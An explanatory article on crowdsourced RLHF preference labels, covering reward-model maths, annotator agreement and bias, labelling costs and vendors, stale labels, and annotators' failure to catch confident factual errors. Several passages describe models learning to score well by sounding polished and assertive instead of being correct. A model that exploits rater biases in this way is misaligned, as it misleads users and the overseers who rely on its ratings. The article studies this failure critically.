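# Crowdsourced Human Preference Labels: Cost, Delay, Attention to Form over Correctness, and Unrepresentative Annotators

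## How preference labels are collected and used in training

A preference label records that a person judged one response from an AI language model better than another response to the same prompt. Companies that build chatbots collect many of these labels because much of what people want from an answer, such as clarity, tact or the right amount of detail, is hard to write down as a rule but fairly easy to recognise. The standard way to train on the labels is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The developer first uses them to train a separate reward model, which gives any response a single score for how much people are likely to prefer it. The developer then trains the language model itself, called the policy, to produce responses that score well.

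The method is older than today's chatbots. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) applied it to simulated robots and Atari games, asking people to choose between video clips one or two seconds long. About an hour of this feedback was enough to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip. OpenAI later applied the method to its language model GPT-3 and called the result InstructGPT. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) reported that annotators preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion.

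People no longer supply all the labels. In mathematics, for instance, a program can check answers and pair a correct one with an incorrect one. Language models can also judge responses. According to Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, it is not publicly known how much of the preference data behind the latest models comes from humans.

### One label, from prompt to pick

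A prompt might ask why the moon looks bigger near the horizon. Response A correctly says in two sentences that the effect is an illusion of perception. Response B has several paragraphs under headings and confidently makes the false claim that the atmosphere magnifies the moon like a lens. An annotator (anyone who gives preference labels) reads both and marks a preference on a scale, commonly one with five points: A much better, A better, a tie, B better, B much better. Some early projects used eight points, which rules out ties. Developers commonly reduce the mark to a record of which response won, so the finer grades often go unused.

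An annotator can also rank several responses at once. Ouyang and colleagues had annotators rank four to nine responses per prompt. Ranking nine responses yields 36 pairwise labels, though these are far from independent. When the researchers shuffled all the pairs into one dataset, the reward model overfitted after a single pass. They fixed this by processing all the pairs from each prompt together.

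The usefulness of labels also depends on which model wrote the responses. Models phrase things differently, and Lambert describes a working assumption in the field that labels help most when they are on-policy, meaning that the responses come from the current version of the model being trained or a closely related one. A developer therefore cannot simply buy one large dataset and reuse it indefinitely.

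The preferred response can be incorrect. If A and B had both wrongly given the atmosphere as the cause, the annotator could still have chosen the clearer one, and training would have used that label like any other.

### Who does the picking

Crowdworkers sign up through an open online platform and earn money by the task or hour. Contracted specialists work for a developer or its data vendor for the length of a project, usually under detailed written instructions. Lambert writes that professional workforces now generate the datasets for the most popular models. The InstructGPT labelers fell between these two groups. OpenAI found about 40 contractors through the freelance platform Upwork and the vendor Scale AI, screened them with a test, trained them, and answered their questions in a shared chat room.

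Volunteer voters are the remaining kind, and they produce most of the preference labelling that the public sees. On the website Arena, formerly Chatbot Arena, a visitor types a prompt, reads answers from two anonymous models and votes for the better one. According to Arena's *How It Works*, the site reveals the models' names only after the vote and passes some of the feedback to developers. Arena describes its voters as a mix of AI enthusiasts, students, researchers, developers and everyday users. *AI大模型周榜* (2026), a weekly digest of the rankings by the Chinese technology site IT之家, listed 72,099 votes for a single model in early September 2026.

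Paid annotators often judge answers to a stranger's question and have to guess what the stranger wanted, a problem Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged in their own data. Arena voters judge answers to their own questions, so they know what they wanted. But nobody selects these voters or gives them a standard beyond their own needs, so the votes depend on who takes part and what they choose to ask.

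### Why comparisons

Developers ask people to compare answers because recognizing a good answer is easier than writing one. For example, few people could steer a robot with many joints through a backflip, but almost anyone can tell which of two attempts looks more like one. Developers also ask people to write ideal answers, but for an earlier stage of training.

Annotators could also score each answer out of ten, but one person may give a seven where another gives a five, and the same person's scoring may drift over an afternoon. Comparisons don't need a common scale. Christiano and colleagues found comparisons easier for people to give in some domains and just as useful for learning what they wanted. People took three to five seconds to compare a pair of video clips, but reading two long chatbot answers properly takes far longer.

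What comparisons give up is any absolute level. A thousand labels can establish that A beats B without establishing that A is any good.

### From picks to a reward score

To turn picks into scores, developers use the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 for ranking things by paired contests. It assumes that each response has a score and that only the difference between two scores matters:

$$P(A \succ B \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,A) - r(x,B)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

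Here $x$ is the prompt, $A \succ B$ means that an annotator prefers A to B, and $r(x,A)$ is the score of response A to that prompt. The function $\sigma$ converts the difference between the two scores into a probability between 0 and 1, which is 50% when the scores are equal. If moon answer A scores 1.5 and B scores 0.5, the difference is 1, and the formula gives a 73% chance that an annotator picks A.

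Chess ratings and Arena's leaderboard work on the same principle. On Arena's scale, a 400-point lead corresponds to ten-to-one odds of winning. In the September ranking that IT之家 reported, the top model had 1507 points and the twelfth had 1489. By the standard conversion, the top model would win only about 53% of contests between the two, excluding ties.

The reward model is usually a language model with its output layer changed so that it produces one number. Training adjusts its parameters, written $\theta$, to make the recorded picks as probable as possible, which means minimising this loss:

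$$L(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,\,y_w,\,y_l)\sim D}\Big[\log \sigma\big(r_\theta(x,y_w) - r_\theta(x,y_l)\big)\Big]$$

$D$ is the dataset of labels, $y_w$ is the response that won, $y_l$ is the one that lost, and $\mathbb{E}$ means the average over the dataset. With the scores above, the loss is 0.31 (minus the natural logarithm of 0.73) if the annotator picks A and 1.31 if the annotator picks B. A pick for B also changes the scores more, because the model gave it only a 27% chance. The loss has no term for whether a response is true, so if most annotators choose the lens explanation, training raises its score and the scores of responses that resemble it.

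Adding the same constant to every score leaves the loss unchanged, so the scores have no natural zero. OpenAI shifted the scores so that answers written by its annotators averaged zero.

### Training the policy

Once the reward model exists, the policy can practise without any human present. OpenAI's InstructGPT runs used 31,000 prompts with no labels attached. The policy wrote a response, the reward model scored it, and a reinforcement learning algorithm made high-scoring responses more likely. The objective has two parts:

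$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim Q,\; y\sim \pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[\, r_\theta(x,y) - \beta\, k(x,y) \,\big], \qquad k(x,y) = \ln \pi(y\mid x) - \ln \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$$

$Q$ is the set of practice prompts, $\pi(y\mid x)$ is the probability that the policy writes response $y$ to prompt $x$, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference policy, a frozen copy of the model from before this stage. The term $k(x,y)$ measures how much more likely the response has become since then. Its average is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution has moved from another, and $\beta$ controls how strongly that movement is penalized. The penalty is needed because the reward model is reliable only for responses somewhat like those that annotators saw. If the policy moves too far from the reference, it can produce text that scores highly but that no person would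 like.

In the moon example, suppose the reference policy writes only A or B, each half the time, and $\beta$ is 0.5. Because A's score is 1 point higher than B's, the best possible policy multiplies the odds of A over B by $e^{1/0.5}$, about 7.4, and so writes A 88% of the time. At that point, A's score minus its penalty equals B's score plus the bonus for having become rarer (both come to 1.22), so no further shift would improve the policy's penalized score. Halving $\beta$ raises A's share to 98%, so a modest preference among annotators can become near-certain behavior in the model.

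Some developers skip the separate reward model. Direct Preference Optimization, the best-known alternative, trains the policy directly on the labels, so flaws in the labels still affect the policy.

### How far annotators agree

The usual check on labels is inter-annotator agreement, the share of items on which two annotators give the same label. Ouyang and colleagues measured 72.6% among the annotators who produced their training data and 77.3% among a separate group who did not. Their reward models predicted the training annotators' choices 72.4% of the time, about as often as those annotators agreed with each other.

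Raw agreement flatters the annotators, since two people tossing coins would agree half the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

$p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected if each annotator picked at random while keeping their usual rate of choosing each option. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance. If both annotators choose each option equally often, $p_e$ is 0.5, and 73% raw agreement gives a kappa of 0.23/0.5, or 0.46. If both instead chose the left-hand response 80% of the time, they would agree on 68% of items by chance, and the same 73% would give a kappa of 0.16.

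Neither figure shows why people disagree. If every pair had one right answer and annotators made mistakes independently, an error rate of about 16% each would produce 73% agreement. Annotators who made no mistakes but whose tastes split 84 to 16 on every pair would produce the same agreement. Better checking can reduce mistakes, but a split in taste may be something the developer should know about. Coyne (2026) concludes in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* that agreement is a sensible test when annotators are applying the developer's standard or judging a matter of fact, but not when their job is to represent a population whose members disagree.

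### Random error and shared bias

Some labels are plain mistakes, and the harm they do depends on whether the mistakes point the same way. Let $p$ be the share of annotators who would prefer A on careful reading, and let each label flip with probability $e$, whichever response the annotator favoured. A then gets the votes for A that survive plus the votes for B that flip:

$$p_{\text{obs}} = p(1-e) + (1-p)e = (1-2e)\,p + e$$

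With $p$ at 70% and $e$ at 0.2, A's observed share is 62%. A keeps its majority, as it would for any $e$ below one half, but the signal is weaker. The score difference that best fits the labels drops from 0.85 to 0.49, and it takes about 65 labels instead of 21 to put A's share two standard errors above 50%. Christiano and colleagues allowed for some of this error in their reward model by assuming that a person answers at random 10% of the time, which is equivalent to an $e$ of 0.05.

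Experiments agree with the arithmetic fairly well. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, swapped winners and losers at random in a public preference dataset and trained two small reward models on the result. The average score gap between winners and losers halved when 16% of the labels were swapped for one model and 33% for the other. With 10% of labels swapped, accuracy at picking the winner fell by only 0.9 percentage points, so a developer who watches only accuracy could miss the damage. In a simulation with 300,000 labels, *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) added noise that changed 33.6% of them, and the scaling trend that its theory predicts still appeared, though less clearly. The paper suggests the trend was less clear because noisy labels need larger samples before the errors average out.

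Real labeling errors are unlikely to be spread this evenly across pairs. *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) models the chance of a flipped label as depending on the pair, which seems more realistic, since people make more mistakes when the two responses are close. Errors on close pairs also do more damage. When Wu swapped the labels on only the 30% of pairs with the narrowest score gaps, the reward signal nearly vanished, while swapping the 30% with the widest gaps left most of it intact.

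Error that favours one side is worse still. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, notes that an annotator may reward confidence even when the answer is wrong. Suppose 70% of annotators would choose the correct moon answer, A, if they checked, but 40% of them skip the check and choose the long, confident wrong answer. Only 10% of the other annotators make the opposite mistake and choose A. A then receives 0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.1, or 45%, of the labels, and the wrong answer wins. Collecting more labels makes this worse in a sense. With 100 labels, A still has roughly a 13% chance of coming out ahead by luck, but with 10,000 it has practically none, and the developer ends up very sure of the wrong result.

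A shared bias can also matter after training even if it is too small to notice in any one pair. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, work through a hypothetical case in which stressful working conditions bias many annotators in the same direction. If a fifth of the labels come from annotators under such conditions, who are 15 percentage points more likely to pick one style of answer, an even split becomes 53 to 47. The fitted score gap is then 0.12, but the ideal policy multiplies the odds of that style by $e^{0.12/\beta}$. This is a factor of 20 at $\beta = 0.04$, the standard setting in the experiments on response length in *A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Xu and colleagues, 2023). Real training may not reach this ideal, and nobody has measured the stress effect in preference labelling, so the example shows only how large an effect a small, consistent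 bias could have.

Preference labels are expensive and slow to collect, and annotators often favor long, confident and polished answers without checking whether they are correct. Annotators also disagree with one another, and as a group they differ from the people the model serves. Spending more to collect more labels averages out random error but does not reduce biases that annotators share.

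## What labels cost and how long they take

Most of the price of a preference label pays for the time it takes someone to read two answers properly. Suppose a developer wants 100,000 comparisons, has three annotators label each one because annotators often disagree, and allows five minutes per label. That makes 300,000 labels and 25,000 hours of work. Wages come to $500,000 at $20 an hour, or $2.5 million at $100 an hour. With 200 people working 30 hours a week, the job takes a little over four weeks.

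The developer's bill is larger than the wages. Somebody has to review the labels, the vendor that recruits the annotators keeps a margin, and part of what arrives will be unusable. The price per usable comparison is roughly

$$C = \frac{k\,t\,w\,(1+q)}{(1-m)(1-d)}$$

Here $k$ is the number of annotators per comparison, $t$ is the hours per label and $w$ is hourly pay. Review adds a fraction $q$ to the hours, the vendor keeps a share $m$ of its price, and the developer discards a share $d$ of the comparisons. The table continues the example with $q$ at 10%, $m$ at 33% and $d$ at 20%. The 33% is a real vendor's margin, but the other two values are plausible guesses.

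| Running price per comparison | At $20 an hour | At $100 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| One five-minute label | $1.67 | $8.33 |
| Three annotators | $5.00 | $25.00 |
| Plus quality review | $5.50 | $27.50 |
| Plus vendor margin | $8.21 | $41.04 |
| Plus discarded comparisons | $10.26 | $51.31 |

The 100,000 usable comparisons now cost about $1.03 million or $5.13 million in total, roughly double the wages alone. Reviewing labels and replacing bad ones also lengthens the schedule from four weeks to nearly six.

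### Published prices and timings

Five minutes may be too little for long answers. CH-Wang, Svegliato and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans*, timed annotators who read a deliberately difficult question and two long responses. Choosing between the responses took 419 seconds on average, just under seven minutes, after the researchers removed outliers such as long breaks. At that pace, the wages in the example rise from $500,000 to about $700,000. When annotators also marked the passages they liked and disliked and gave reasons, the average rose by only 36 seconds, so reading and deciding evidently took most of the time.

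The usual published price for a human label is far lower than the figures in the table. *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (Lee et al., first posted in September 2023) puts it at $0.67 per pair, more than ten times its price for an AI label. Lee and colleagues calculated this by applying Google Cloud's list price for classification work, about $0.11 per 50 words, to the 304 words in an average Reddit post and two candidate summaries. They did not hire anyone at that rate. The estimate covers one annotator and leaves out training and the higher pay of experts. At $20 an hour, $0.67 pays for two minutes of work, which may be enough to compare two short summaries but not two long chatbot answers.

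Expert comparisons cost more, though how much more depends on what an expert's hour is worth. For *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked practising lawyers to judge AI-written legal work and collected 1,530 comparisons and 1,539 checklist scores. They valued the lawyers' time at about $48,500, or $16 per judgment. Comparisons took less than half as long as checklist scores, so they probably account for no more than about $10.50 each. These figures are estimates rather than amounts paid, since much of the work was pro bono. The researchers valued an hour from a partner law firm at $1,000 and an hour from lawyers supplied by the data company Snorkel AI at $125.

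Crowdworkers can be very fast and cheap when the task is short. In *Annotation Quality in Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis* (2026), crowdworkers labelled the opinions in a set of texts within two days, at about £0.41 per text for three annotators, including platform fees. But discarded answers can raise the price considerably. In *Who is the Pronoun Pro?* (2026), people judged whether "they" referred to one person or several. Crowdworkers cost $40.98 per 100 examples, but the researchers kept only some of their answers, and the price per 100 usable examples was $93.33. That corresponds to discarding 56% of the work. Local students cost $68.75 per 100 examples, which is between the two crowdworker prices. Neither study collected preference labels, but discarding answers raises the price of usable preference labels in the same way.

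Vendors rarely publish their margins, but figures have come out for Mercor, a San Francisco company that recruits professionals to produce training data. *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”* (茄子, 2026), citing a financial document obtained by The Information, reported that Mercor pays about two-thirds of its revenue to contractors. Mercor's gross margin was about 27% in 2025 and 33% in the second quarter of 2026, so a developer now pays about $1.49 for every dollar that reaches an annotator. Mercor expects a 56% margin by 2030, which would raise the $1.49 to $2.27.

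### Pay in late 2026

The hourly rate is the hardest number to estimate, because platforms offer very different pay for what looks like the same work. *The AI Training Rate Card*, from AITraining.jobs, tracks the rates that platforms advertise. In the four weeks to 4 December 2026, the median for mathematics and science roles open to US residents was $90 an hour. For law, medicine and finance roles open to US residents, one platform's median was $300 and another's was $24. For roles that require English, regardless of location, platform medians ranged from $12 to $160. The people who get the work may earn less than the advertised rates.

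Specialists get the highest offers. In October, recruiters were offering $400 an hour to civil rights attorneys, $170 to experts in condensed matter physics and up to $120 to software engineers, according to PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026), which cites Bloomberg.

Generalists earn much less. The Alphabet Workers Union (2025) and the advocacy group TechEquity surveyed 160 US data workers between April and July 2025 for *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine* and found a median wage of $15 an hour. They recruited respondents through social media and worker networks, so the sample may lean towards people with complaints. It also includes search raters and content moderators as well as people who label chatbot answers. Still, the survey suggests that $20 an hour is not an unusually low assumption for general work in the US.

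Developers have been moving from cheap crowdwork towards professionals. One reason is that chatbots trained on people's ratings became good at sounding clever without becoming reliable enough to be useful, according to *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), a feature on the Chinese news site ifeng. AI companies responded by paying professionals to spell out what good work looks like in their fields. PYMNTS reports that experts now make up 30% of participants on Prolific, a British data-work platform. The new workforce includes laid-off office workers, underemployed writers and recent graduates with advanced degrees, according to bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026).

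A high hourly rate does not necessarily mean a good income. Mercor pays 30,000 contractors more than $4 million a day, according to a New York Times article that The Star ran as *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026). Divided equally, that is about $133 each per day, or an hour and a half of work at $90 an hour. Some of this money also pays for work other than preference labels. The ifeng feature follows a former journalist whose first Mercor project involved writing questions, ideal answers and detailed lists of criteria, at several hours per task. Expert rates therefore show what a developer might have to pay for an expert's comparison, but not how many of these comparisons developers buy.

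### Time limits and unpaid hours

In the survey by AWU-CWA and TechEquity, 69% of data workers had a target time for each task, and more than half of those said it was often too short to do the task accurately. A former worker on the platform Outlier described having five minutes to read an essay-length text, grade it and write feedback. On some projects, a task expired when its maximum time ran out, and the worker received no pay for it.

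These complaints are plausible given the 419 seconds that CH-Wang and colleagues measured. An annotator who needs seven minutes and gets paid for five can skim, skip the task or work two minutes for free. More than 60% of respondents said they at least occasionally skipped tasks or passed them on for lack of time. A survey can't measure how many bad labels result, but a developer who cuts the time per label to save money should probably expect some.

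Workers also put in unpaid hours. In the same survey, 26% received no pay for training (56% among independent contractors), and 53% received none for the tests that qualify them for work. Two-thirds spent at least three hours a week waiting for tasks, but only 30% earned anything for time without tasks. Someone who works the median 29 hours at the median $15 an hour and waits another eight hours unpaid averages about $11.76 an hour overall. AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Revolution Comes With the Exploitation of Gig Workers*, based on more than 50 interviews with contractors for Outlier and its competitors, also found that Outlier mostly did not pay for training and meetings.

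### The vendor contract

Lambert describes a small vendor contract that might cost about $500,000 and last six weeks, with weekly deliveries of labels. At the prices in the table, $500,000 would buy about 49,000 usable comparisons from $20-an-hour annotators but fewer than 10,000 from $100-an-hour experts.

The first deliveries are largely for calibration. The developer and vendor agree on detailed instructions beforehand, but some problems only show up once real labels arrive, so developers expect to throw away more of the early batches than the later ones. If all six deliveries are the same size and the first two are useless, each usable label costs 50% more. The developer hopes to see the model improving by the fourth or fifth week. A team whose training software isn't ready by then has to keep buying labels, perhaps on responses from a model it has little confidence in.

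Postponing labeling is difficult because vendors plan their workforces weeks or months ahead, and buyers must book work in high-demand fields such as mathematics and coding weeks in advance. Vendors also favor large or prestigious customers, and some have delivered what they promised only after a customer threatened legal or financial action. Lambert thinks developers probably spend millions of dollars on data that is never used in a final model.

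A vendor can also become unavailable. Meta suspended its work with Mercor after a security incident in March 2026 and had not resumed it by July, according to a Wired report that 茄子 cites. Annotators can lose work just as suddenly. The former journalist in the ifeng feature had worked on the first project for two days when Mercor suspended it, and a supervisor announced its cancellation a few days later. The next offer allowed 45 minutes between signing the contract and an introductory video call on a Sunday evening. Annotators hired this way will need time to learn what the new client wants, which may partly explain why early batches are poor.

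### Why labels go stale

The delay matters more because labels lose value as training changes the model whose responses were judged. If a developer updates its model every week during the four-week job described above, the oldest labels will apply to responses from a model several versions out of date by the time the last labels arrive.

*Llama 2* (2023) describes how Meta bought 1,418,091 comparisons in 14 weekly batches, which grew from 5,561 comparisons in the first to 249,356 in the last. Before each new round of tuning, Meta gathered fresh labels on the latest models' responses, because a reward model's accuracy can fall quickly on responses unlike those in its training data. If each comparison took five minutes and annotators worked 30 hours a week, the first batch would have needed about 15 people and the last almost 700. Meta says that later batches grew because it brought in more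 annotators and because they became more efficient with practice.

The work also got harder. The average length of an example rose from 547 to 1,008 tokens (word fragments, each about three-quarters of an English word). As the models improved, their responses became more alike in quality, and annotators more often marked the winner as negligibly better or said they were unsure. Meta's reward model for helpfulness agreed with annotators on 80.7% of helpfulness comparisons where one response was significantly better, but on only 54.7% of the closest ones. So as its model improves, a developer may pay more for each label and learn less from it.

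Old labels can mislead, as a small example shows. Suppose people value a response with $c$ caveats at $c - c^2/8$, so its value rises up to four caveats and then falls. The original model writes between zero and two caveats, and people value these responses at 0, 0.875 and 1.5. A reward model that can only fit a straight line learns that each caveat adds about 0.75, so training pushes the policy towards more caveats. At eight caveats, the reward model gives a score of about 6, but people like the response no better than one with none. Another million labels on the original responses would not correct the line, because none of those responses has more than two caveats. Labels on the current responses would show the error, since by the Bradley–Terry formula about 71% of people would pick seven caveats over eight.

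Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, state the general result:

$$L_{\text{new}}(\theta_{\text{old}}) \;\ge\; L_{\text{new}}(\theta_{\text{new}})$$

$L_{\text{new}}$ is the reward model's average loss on pairs of current responses. The parameters $\theta_{\text{old}}$ best fit unlimited labels on the old responses, and $\theta_{\text{new}}$ best fit unlimited labels on the current ones. The inequality holds because $\theta_{\text{new}}$ gives the lowest possible $L_{\text{new}}$ by definition. It matters because a reward model usually can't reproduce human preferences exactly, so the best parameters depend on which responses it has to fit.

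Their remedy needs no new labels. They retrain the reward model on the old pairs but give more weight to pairs that the current policy would be likely to write:

$$\text{weight} = \frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(y_w\mid x)\,\pi_{\text{new}}(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_w\mid x)\,\pi_{\text{old}}(y_l\mid x)}$$

They tested it on summaries of Reddit posts, using a large reward model in place of human judges. A one-billion-parameter policy beat the reference summaries 62.9% of the time after ordinary training and 73.6% with their three-stage method. It is unclear how much of this gain came from the weights, because the method also moves the reference policy in the KL penalty forward at each stage. In a single-run comparison, that change alone accounted for about 8 of the 12 points gained. The researchers also raised the weights to the power 0.001 to keep them stable, so even a pair that had become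 a million times more likely counted barely more than any other. Weighting can't show how people would judge a response with eight caveats if none of the old responses had more than two.

Some evidence suggests that fresh labels are not always necessary. *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice* (2025) reports that training a model on its own current responses was not always effective, and that responses from a more distant model sometimes improved it. The paper concludes that the mismatch between old and new responses may not be the main factor, and also examines how varied and how good the responses are. Its experiments used Direct Preference Optimization, which has no separate reward model to go out of date. Meta also found no harm from adding public preference datasets to Llama 2's reward training, even though their responses came from other models or from people.

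Old labels seem to lose some value but remain useful. For Llama 3, Meta ran six rounds of training and gathered new labels in each. According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), it trained the reward model on every label it had at the time but used only the latest batches for Direct Preference Optimization. It is hard to say how much a developer should spend on fresh labels. *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (2026) gives a theoretical argument for collecting labels on responses from a model close to the current policy, but it does not work out how many to buy.

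### Labelling costs compared with computing costs

Zhu and Kang estimated in *Human Data is (Probably) More Expensive Than Compute for Training Frontier LLMs* that AI developers' spending on labelling in 2024 was about 3.1 times the marginal cost of computing for leading models. They compared the total estimated revenues of major labelling vendors, including Scale AI, Surge AI, Mercor and Labelbox, with the total reported costs of training top models released that year, such as GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B.

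The two totals cover different things. Vendors' revenue includes written answers, test questions and every other service they sell, to any customer and for any model, released or not. The computing total covers only the final training runs of a handful of models, and excludes earlier experiments, failed runs and the cost of building data centers. Both choices raise the ratio. Leaving out smaller vendors and annotators whom developers hire directly lowers it, though probably by less. The ratio is reasonable evidence that human data was a major expense in 2024, but not that preference labels cost more than computing.

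Zhu and Kang's growth figures need even more caution. They report that labelling costs rose 88-fold from 2023 to 2024 while computing costs rose 1.3-fold, and they attribute most of the labelling increase to Mercor, whose annualized revenue grew from $1 million to $100 million. But Scale AI alone had revenue of about $870 million in 2024, so Mercor's extra $99 million could not have driven an 88-fold rise in the total. The 88-fold figure looks more like an average of the companies' separate growth rates.

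They also discuss MiniMax-M1, a reasoning model whose reinforcement learning used about $500,000 of computing and 140,000 training examples. At an assumed $100 per example, human labelling would have cost $14 million, or 28 times as much as the computing. At $1.67 per label, the rate in the budget above, the same number of labels would cost about $234,000, less than half the cost of the computing. The comparison depends almost entirely on whether an example needs hours of an expert's time or a few minutes of a generalist's.

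Spending on human data was still growing fast in 2026. Mercor took in $614 million in the first half of the year, up 70% on a year earlier, and about 91% of it came from companies that build foundation models, according to 茄子. By June its revenue was running at $2 billion a year. If two-thirds of that went to contractors, they would receive about $3.7 million a day, close to the $4 million reported in August. These sums also cover model evaluation and other expert work, so they are only an upper limit on what Mercor's customers spent on preference labels.

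## Why annotators miss factual errors

An annotator can see at a glance that a response is fluent, well organised and confidently worded, but checking whether it is true takes longer. An annotator who skips that check can judge only by appearances, which is how the wrong answer won in the moon example.

Paying annotators per task gives them a reason to skip fact-checking. For *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) paid crowdworkers £0.30 to score a pair of responses for quality and £0.60 to check a pair for errors. For the error check, they told annotators to look facts up on Google or Wikipedia. Median pay was more than £13 an hour, which implies that a typical annotator spent under a minute and a half scoring a pair and under three minutes checking one. If that annotator had spent an extra minute on each of three claims, they would have earned about £6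 an hour instead of £13.

Attention checks do not ensure that annotators catch factual errors. The researchers planted responses written for a different prompt, and annotators rated them below the proper response more than 97% of the time, so nearly everyone was reading. But crowdworkers hired on the same terms missed most of the factual errors that the researchers found.

### Errors that barely affect the score

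In the first of two experiments, Hosking and colleagues measured which kinds of error lower an output's overall score. They used 900 responses to prompts for news summaries, product descriptions and how-to instructions. The responses came from four language models (MPT 30B, Falcon 40B and two of Cohere's Command models) and from human-written reference answers. One group of crowdworkers marked each response for ten types of error: harmful content, poor fluency, overstepping what a chatbot can do, repetition, refusal of a reasonable request, wrong format, irrelevance, factual error, inconsistency with the prompt, and self-contradiction. A different group scored the same responses from 1 to 5 by whatever criteria they thought important. Including quality checks, the experiment produced 4,440 annotations.

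The researchers then fitted a regression of the form

$$\text{score} \approx a - \sum_{k=1}^{10} w_k e_k$$

where $e_k$ records whether annotators marked error $k$ in an output, $w_k$ is the number of points that the error takes off the score, and $a$ is the score of an output with no errors. They used a lasso regression, which pushes small weights to zero. Refusal had the largest weight. Factual errors and inconsistency with the prompt, such as a summary that misstates the article, had much smaller ones. Four error types had no weight at all, but each occurred in fewer than 1% of outputs, too rarely to measure properly.

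Factual errors are much harder to spot than refusals. Crowdworkers' chance-corrected agreement was 0.94 on whether a response was a refusal and 0.64 on whether it contained a factual error.

Factual errors may have received a small weight because people noticed them and didn't much mind, or because the crowdworkers who marked errors marked many of them incorrectly, which would shrink the regression weight. Two findings suggest the second explanation. Crowdworkers marked more factual errors in the planted off-topic responses, although the instructions told them to judge facts regardless of the request. The researchers suspect that a bad first impression affects every later judgment. Crowdworkers also reported factual errors in 8.3% of the human-written reference answers, a higher rate than for any of the models. Under either explanation, a reward model trained on such scores would learn to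 avoid refusals long before it learned to avoid falsehoods.

People can take errors into account if they look for them first. The crowdworkers who checked for errors before giving overall scores gave scores that reflected almost every type of error more closely than those of people who had not checked.

### Confident wrong answers

The second experiment tested whether tone changes how many errors people find. Hosking and colleagues generated 1,500 outputs, some from prompts with a hidden instruction to sound cautious or authoritative, or to use simple or technical language. They dropped the reference answers and added Meta's Llama 2 13B Chat. Three separate groups of crowdworkers scored quality, marked errors, and rated how assertive and complex each output was, producing 7,200 annotations in total. Because the instructions could change how many errors the outputs actually contained, the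 researchers checked 300 examples for each type of error themselves.

The table gives the share of outputs that each side marked as factually wrong, leaving out refusals.

| Style requested | Crowdworkers | Researchers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |
| Simple language | 5.1% | 25.0% |
| Technical language | 4.4% | 18.6% |

Crowdworkers reported far fewer factual errors than the researchers in every style. They also marked three times as many errors in cautious text as in assertive text, whereas the researchers found half as many in the cautious text. Cautious outputs tended to be shorter, so they made fewer claims that could be wrong. Inconsistency with the prompt followed the same pattern. Crowdworkers marked it in 2.6% of assertive outputs and 8.5% of cautious ones, while the researchers marked it in 19.3% and 14.6%.

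These numbers are less precise than they look, because splitting 300 examples across five styles leaves about 60 per style. The researchers' 24.6% is roughly 14 outputs, and their 12.5% is about six. The gap between the researchers and the crowdworkers was 22 percentage points for assertive text and 5 for cautious text. By a rough calculation, the difference between those gaps is a little over twice its standard error, so tone probably matters, but the size of its effect is quite uncertain. The finding that crowdworkers undercount errors overall is much more certain. The researchers concede that their own checks were not strictly unbiased.

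Quality scores also correlated with assertiveness (0.68) and complexity (0.53). This doesn't show that sounding confident raises scores, because a model may state a good answer more firmly, or annotators may call a response assertive because they like it. The hidden instructions don't isolate the effect of tone either, because asking for caution also raised the refusal rate from 3.5% to 24% and shortened the responses. Either change could lower scores on its own. A cleaner test would keep every claim the same and vary only the hedging.

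All the models in these experiments date from 2023 or earlier, and a fifth of their ordinary answers contained a factual error. Current models probably make fewer obvious mistakes, so these percentages aren't reliable estimates for them. The remaining mistakes may be harder to spot, though, and annotators still have the same reasons not to check for them.

### Citations that don't support the claim

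Citations might help annotators catch errors, since a link gives them a quick way to check a claim. They might also make an answer look more reliable. In *Search Arena*, Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025) collected 12,652 votes from Chatbot Arena's volunteers between March and May 2025 on answers from chatbots that search the web.

For about 800 conversations, the researchers had a language model split each answer into claims and judge whether the web page cited for each claim supported it, contradicted it or was irrelevant. They added the number of citations of each kind to the Bradley–Terry model. Supporting citations had a coefficient of 0.29 and irrelevant ones 0.27. An answer with one standard deviation more citations of either kind than an otherwise equal rival would win about 57% of votes. Citations that contradicted the claim had no significant effect.

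Voters evidently didn't reward relevance much, but the irrelevant citations themselves may not have won votes. The analysis is correlational, and answers with many citations may be better in other ways, for instance because the model searched more widely. They may also be longer, and voters favoured longer answers. The "irrelevant" category also includes pages on a neighbouring topic and claims that go slightly beyond what the page says, which would be hard to catch even for a voter who clicked the link. The analysis found no penalty for contradictions, perhaps because voters never noticed them or because 800 conversations were too few to detect one.

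In *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data*, Hou, Daumé and colleagues (2026) analysed 12,249 comparisons from SciArena, where researchers vote on answers to scientific questions. With length, content and other features held constant, an answer with one standard deviation more citations than its rival was 3.5 percentage points less likely to win. An answer with a wider spread of sources was 1.8 points more likely to win.

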